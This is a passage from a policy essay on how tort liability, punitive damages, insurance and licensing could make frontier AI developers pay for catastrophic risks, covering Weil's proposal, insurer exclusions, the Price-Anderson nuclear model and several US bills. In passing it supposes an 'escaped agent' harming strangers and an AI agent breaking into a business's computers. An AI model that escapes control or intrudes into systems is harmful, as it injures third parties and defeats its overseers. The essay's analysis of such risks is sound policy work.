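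Weil also wants strict liability. His forum post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* identifies the need to prove negligence and the limits on punitive damages as the two main gaps in current law. His *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier development to blasting, which can injure strangers even when done carefully. The victim of an escaped agent probably wouldn't know that a $700 million precaution existed, let alone be able to prove that the company should have bought it.

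### Objections to Weil's scheme

Weil wrote in the forum post that most objections came from people who doubted the catastrophic risk or his proposal's political prospects. But some objections apply even if the risk is real.

A company might prevent the small accidents and ignore the large one. If a $50 million filter stops the $10 million accident but leaves the catastrophe just as likely, the company's total expected cost is

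$50 million + $500 million = $550 million,

which is less than the $700 million for the real precaution. The company would buy the filter, and everyone else would lose a warning. Weil accepts this problem. His answer is that punitive damages should depend heavily on how closely the two risks move together, so that a court awards little for an accident that a company could prevent without making a catastrophe any less likely. That would be the right formula, but a court would need good evidence on how the risks are connected, and researchers don't have much yet.

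The jury would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that never happened. A licensing agency would need a similar estimate, and would have to make it before any accident had provided evidence. But the agency would only have to decide whether the risk was acceptable, while the jury's estimate would determine the size of the award. If the correct award were $5 billion, a jury whose estimate was wrong by a factor of ten would award $50 billion or $500 million.

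The Constitution may also limit such an award. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation, and here they are 500 times. Weil's best precedent is probably *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), in which the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages for a $19,000 loss, a ratio of 526 to 1, partly because TXO's scheme could have done far more harm than it did. But TXO had acted in bad faith, so a company that made an honest mistake would have a better case for a lower award.

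Somebody also has to receive the $5 billion. If the victim gets it, a company with $10 million in damage collects 500 times its loss. If the state gets it, the victim would gladly settle privately for $100 million, saving the developer about $4.9 billion. The state could require courts to approve such settlements, but it would first have to learn of the accident, and state incident reporting laws mostly apply only when someone is hurt.

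A small developer might not have $5 billion, which brings back the original problem. Weil's plan also includes insurance requirements that increase with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities, according to the description of his Harvard talk (2026). But California does not let insurers pay punitive damages, so unless the state changed that rule, the insurance would not cover the awards that matter most.

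The objection to Weil's argument that I find hardest to answer is that a catastrophe could happen without a smaller accident first. This objection would be out of place in a courtroom, because there would be no earlier accident to sue over.

If the first serious harm from a model is an epidemic, no court could have awarded damages in an earlier case. Only the insurance requirement would have put pressure on the developer in advance.

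### What insurers will cover

Insurers have become less willing to cover AI. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general business liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for several other kinds of policy. These clauses mainly affect businesses that use AI, but a business that can't insure against a chatbot's mistakes has more reason to ask the developer to cover them. Anthropic has made some promises of this kind with no upper limit, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026).

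The developers' own coverage is small. In October 2025, news reports put OpenAI's insurance for emerging AI risks at up to $300 million, though Semafor noted that sources disputed the figure. Even $300 million would cover only 0.03 percent of a $1 trillion catastrophe. OpenAI was considering setting aside investors' money to insure itself, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. Self-insurance helps a company pay claims on time, but it does nothing about the judgment-proof problem because the money already belonged to the company.

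Insurers can cope with many separate accidents much better than with one big one. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses that use AI, and each has a 1 percent chance of losing $1 million in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects to pay $100 million and will almost never pay more than $130 million. If all 10,000 use the same model and a flaw in it hits them together, the insurer faces a 1 percent chance of paying

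10,000 × $1 million = $10 billion.

The expected loss is still $100 million, but the insurer now needs $10 billion in reserve. Kevin Kalinich, head of cyber risk at the insurance broker Aon, said insurers can't afford "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk," according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Plan to Use Investor Funds to Settle Multibillion-Dollar Lawsuits*.

Anthropic told its investors much the same in the first version of its registration statement, which it filed on October 26. The nonprofits seeking a freeze quote the warning from the November 10 version. Anthropic wrote that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage," as quoted in Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (2026). It added that one insurer, or the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm,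 according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

The warning is weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is, but better evidence about insurance, since Anthropic has presumably tried to buy some. The word "expertise" also matters, because an insurer that lacks money can share the risk with others, but one that can't tell a safe model from a dangerous one has no basis for charging a careful company less. In the same filing, Anthropic warned that delaying a release for more tests could hurt its competitive position. So a careful company can expect to lose some business and may never save on insurance.

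Cyber insurance is a discouraging precedent. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to verify customers' security measures. Insurers learned to price the risk but not to reduce it. The paper's first recommendation is a federal database of AI incidents, modeled on the system pilots use to report near misses. The database would be cheap, and insurers could use the data to set prices, but it would take years to fill.

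### The nuclear model

Congress faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when companies would not build nuclear plants because no insurer would cover the worst accident. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 dealt with it by combining insurance with a limit on liability. Today each plant must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors share the excess, up to about $166 million per reactor. With 95 reactors, that makes

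$500 million + 95 × $166 million ≈ $16.3 billion.

The industry owes nothing above that sum, and Congress has promised to consider what else to do for the victims. In return, a plant's operator also takes on its suppliers' liability, and in the most serious accidents it gives up the defense that it was not at fault.

The shared layer of nuclear insurance gives every plant owner a reason to worry about safety at the other owners' plants. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the nuclear industry set up an institute that inspects plants and compares their performance. Cristian Trout argued in 2024 for a comparable system for frontier AI, with limited but strict liability and compulsory insurance, partly because insurers would then press developers to be careful. Experience with cyber insurance suggests that insurers might not apply that pressure, at least for a long time.

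The numbers are also harder for AI. Nuclear power has 95 reactors to share a loss, while there are perhaps six frontier developers. To cover $1 trillion, each would have to pledge about $167 billion, more than Anthropic had on hand in October. If Congress instead copied the nuclear cap, the company in the earlier example would expect to pay at most

1/1,000 × $16.3 billion = $16.3 million,

and would have even less reason to spend $700 million on the precaution than it did with no law at all. The cap does less damage in nuclear power because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses each reactor and can demand the precaution directly. Price-Anderson is therefore a poor argument for using insurance instead of a license, since carrying the insurance is a condition of having one.

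### Bills that widen liability

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would define AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, or selling a system in an unreasonably dangerous condition. State attorneys general and the US attorney general could also sue. The bill would stop developers from using their terms of service to waive these rights and would leave stronger state laws in place.

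This would settle the argument in the families' chatbot lawsuits over whether ChatGPT is a product. The bill also counts financial and reputational injury as harm, which could help a business whose computers an agent had broken into. But it doesn't require insurance or include any version of Weil's punitive damages, so it would not change the company's decision in the example. Victims could more easily win their $1 trillion judgment, and the company would still have only $500 billion to pay it. The SAFE AI Act's rule on unintended actions has the same limit, although that bill would also have the government test the model.

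The AI LEAD Act does not appear to have reached a vote. It will expire with this Congress in January, and Durbin is retiring, so Hawley would need a new partner.

Some states have considered going further. A 2025 Rhode Island bill, S 358, would have made developers strictly liable to people other than the user when a model did something that would be a legal wrong if a person had done it.

### Bills that shield careful companies

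Other bills would reduce liability for developers that meet some standard. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. It would protect a developer from suits over errors that doctors, lawyers and other professionals make with its model, if the developer publishes technical documentation and keeps it up to date. The protection would not cover reckless or willful misconduct. The idea is reasonable, because a doctor is better able than a patient to check a model's answer.

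California's SB 813, also from 2025, would have let the attorney general approve private organizations to certify AI developers. Certification would have helped developers defend themselves in lawsuits over injury or property damage. An Illinois bill from 2026, SB 3444, which OpenAI supported, would have given developers much more protection while requiring much less of them. It would have shielded frontier developers from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did at least $1 billion in property damage, as long as they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. None of the three bills appears to have become law.

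Supporters of a shield argue that juries judge precautions in hindsight, and that a company will invest more in safety if it knows which precautions are enough. This is plausible for precautions that cost less than the liability they remove, but a voluntary standard can't get a company to buy more expensive ones. In the example, a full shield is worth at most $500 million to the company, because that is the liability it expects to pay without one. The company will therefore decline the shield if the standard includes the $700 million precaution, and if the standard leaves it out, the company will accept the shield and still not buy the precaution.

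Congress has shielded manufacturers from lawsuits before. After a wave of suits drove companies out of the vaccine business, it passed a law in 1986 that blocks most suits over the design of childhood vaccines and instead pays injured people from a fund financed by a tax on each dose. The Food and Drug Administration must also approve vaccines before anyone can sell them. The Illinois bill had neither an approval requirement nor a fund.

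### Why many scholars want both

Shavell's companion article, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), showed why using both liability and regulation is generally better than using only one. Regulation alone is inadequate because the regulator doesn't know enough about each company, and liability alone is inadequate because companies may escape suit or be unable to pay.

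Suppose an extra month of testing costs $100 million. At one developer it would prevent $400 million in expected harm, and at another, whose model is much weaker, only $20 million. An official who can't tell the two apart has to require the test from both, for a net gain of

$420 million − $200 million = $220 million,

or from neither. If both companies expect to pay for the harm they do, the first runs the test and the second doesn't, and the net gain is $300 million. The official can then concentrate on the precautions that companies would skip because the harm is too large for them to pay for.

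For this to work, a license must not cancel liability. The Supreme Court has treated medical devices and drugs differently on this point. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it held that federal approval of a heart catheter blocked most state claims over its safety. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, it let a musician who had lost an arm sue over a drug's warning label, even though the Food and Drug Administration had approved the label. A drug company therefore has a reason to update its warnings when it learns something new, even if the agency hasn't asked. AI developers often learn new things about their models, so the drug rule seems the better one to copy.

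People who accept both liability and regulation disagree about which should be primary. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued in 2024 that tort law should mostly fill gaps until the government has real regulation in place. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replied that liability directly addresses the core problem, that developers impose risks on other people without paying for them. An agency has to find out which precautions are worth their cost, whereas a company that pays for its risks will look for them itself. This argument is strong where the company can pay, but for the largest risks it depends on courts accepting Weil's proposed punitive damages or on insurers offering coverage they do not sell today.

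In a 2010 article, Polinsky and Shavell argued that product liability may not be worth its legal costs for widely sold products, because regulation and the fear of losing customers already make manufacturers careful. They were writing about goods such as cars and drugs, which government agencies regulate closely.
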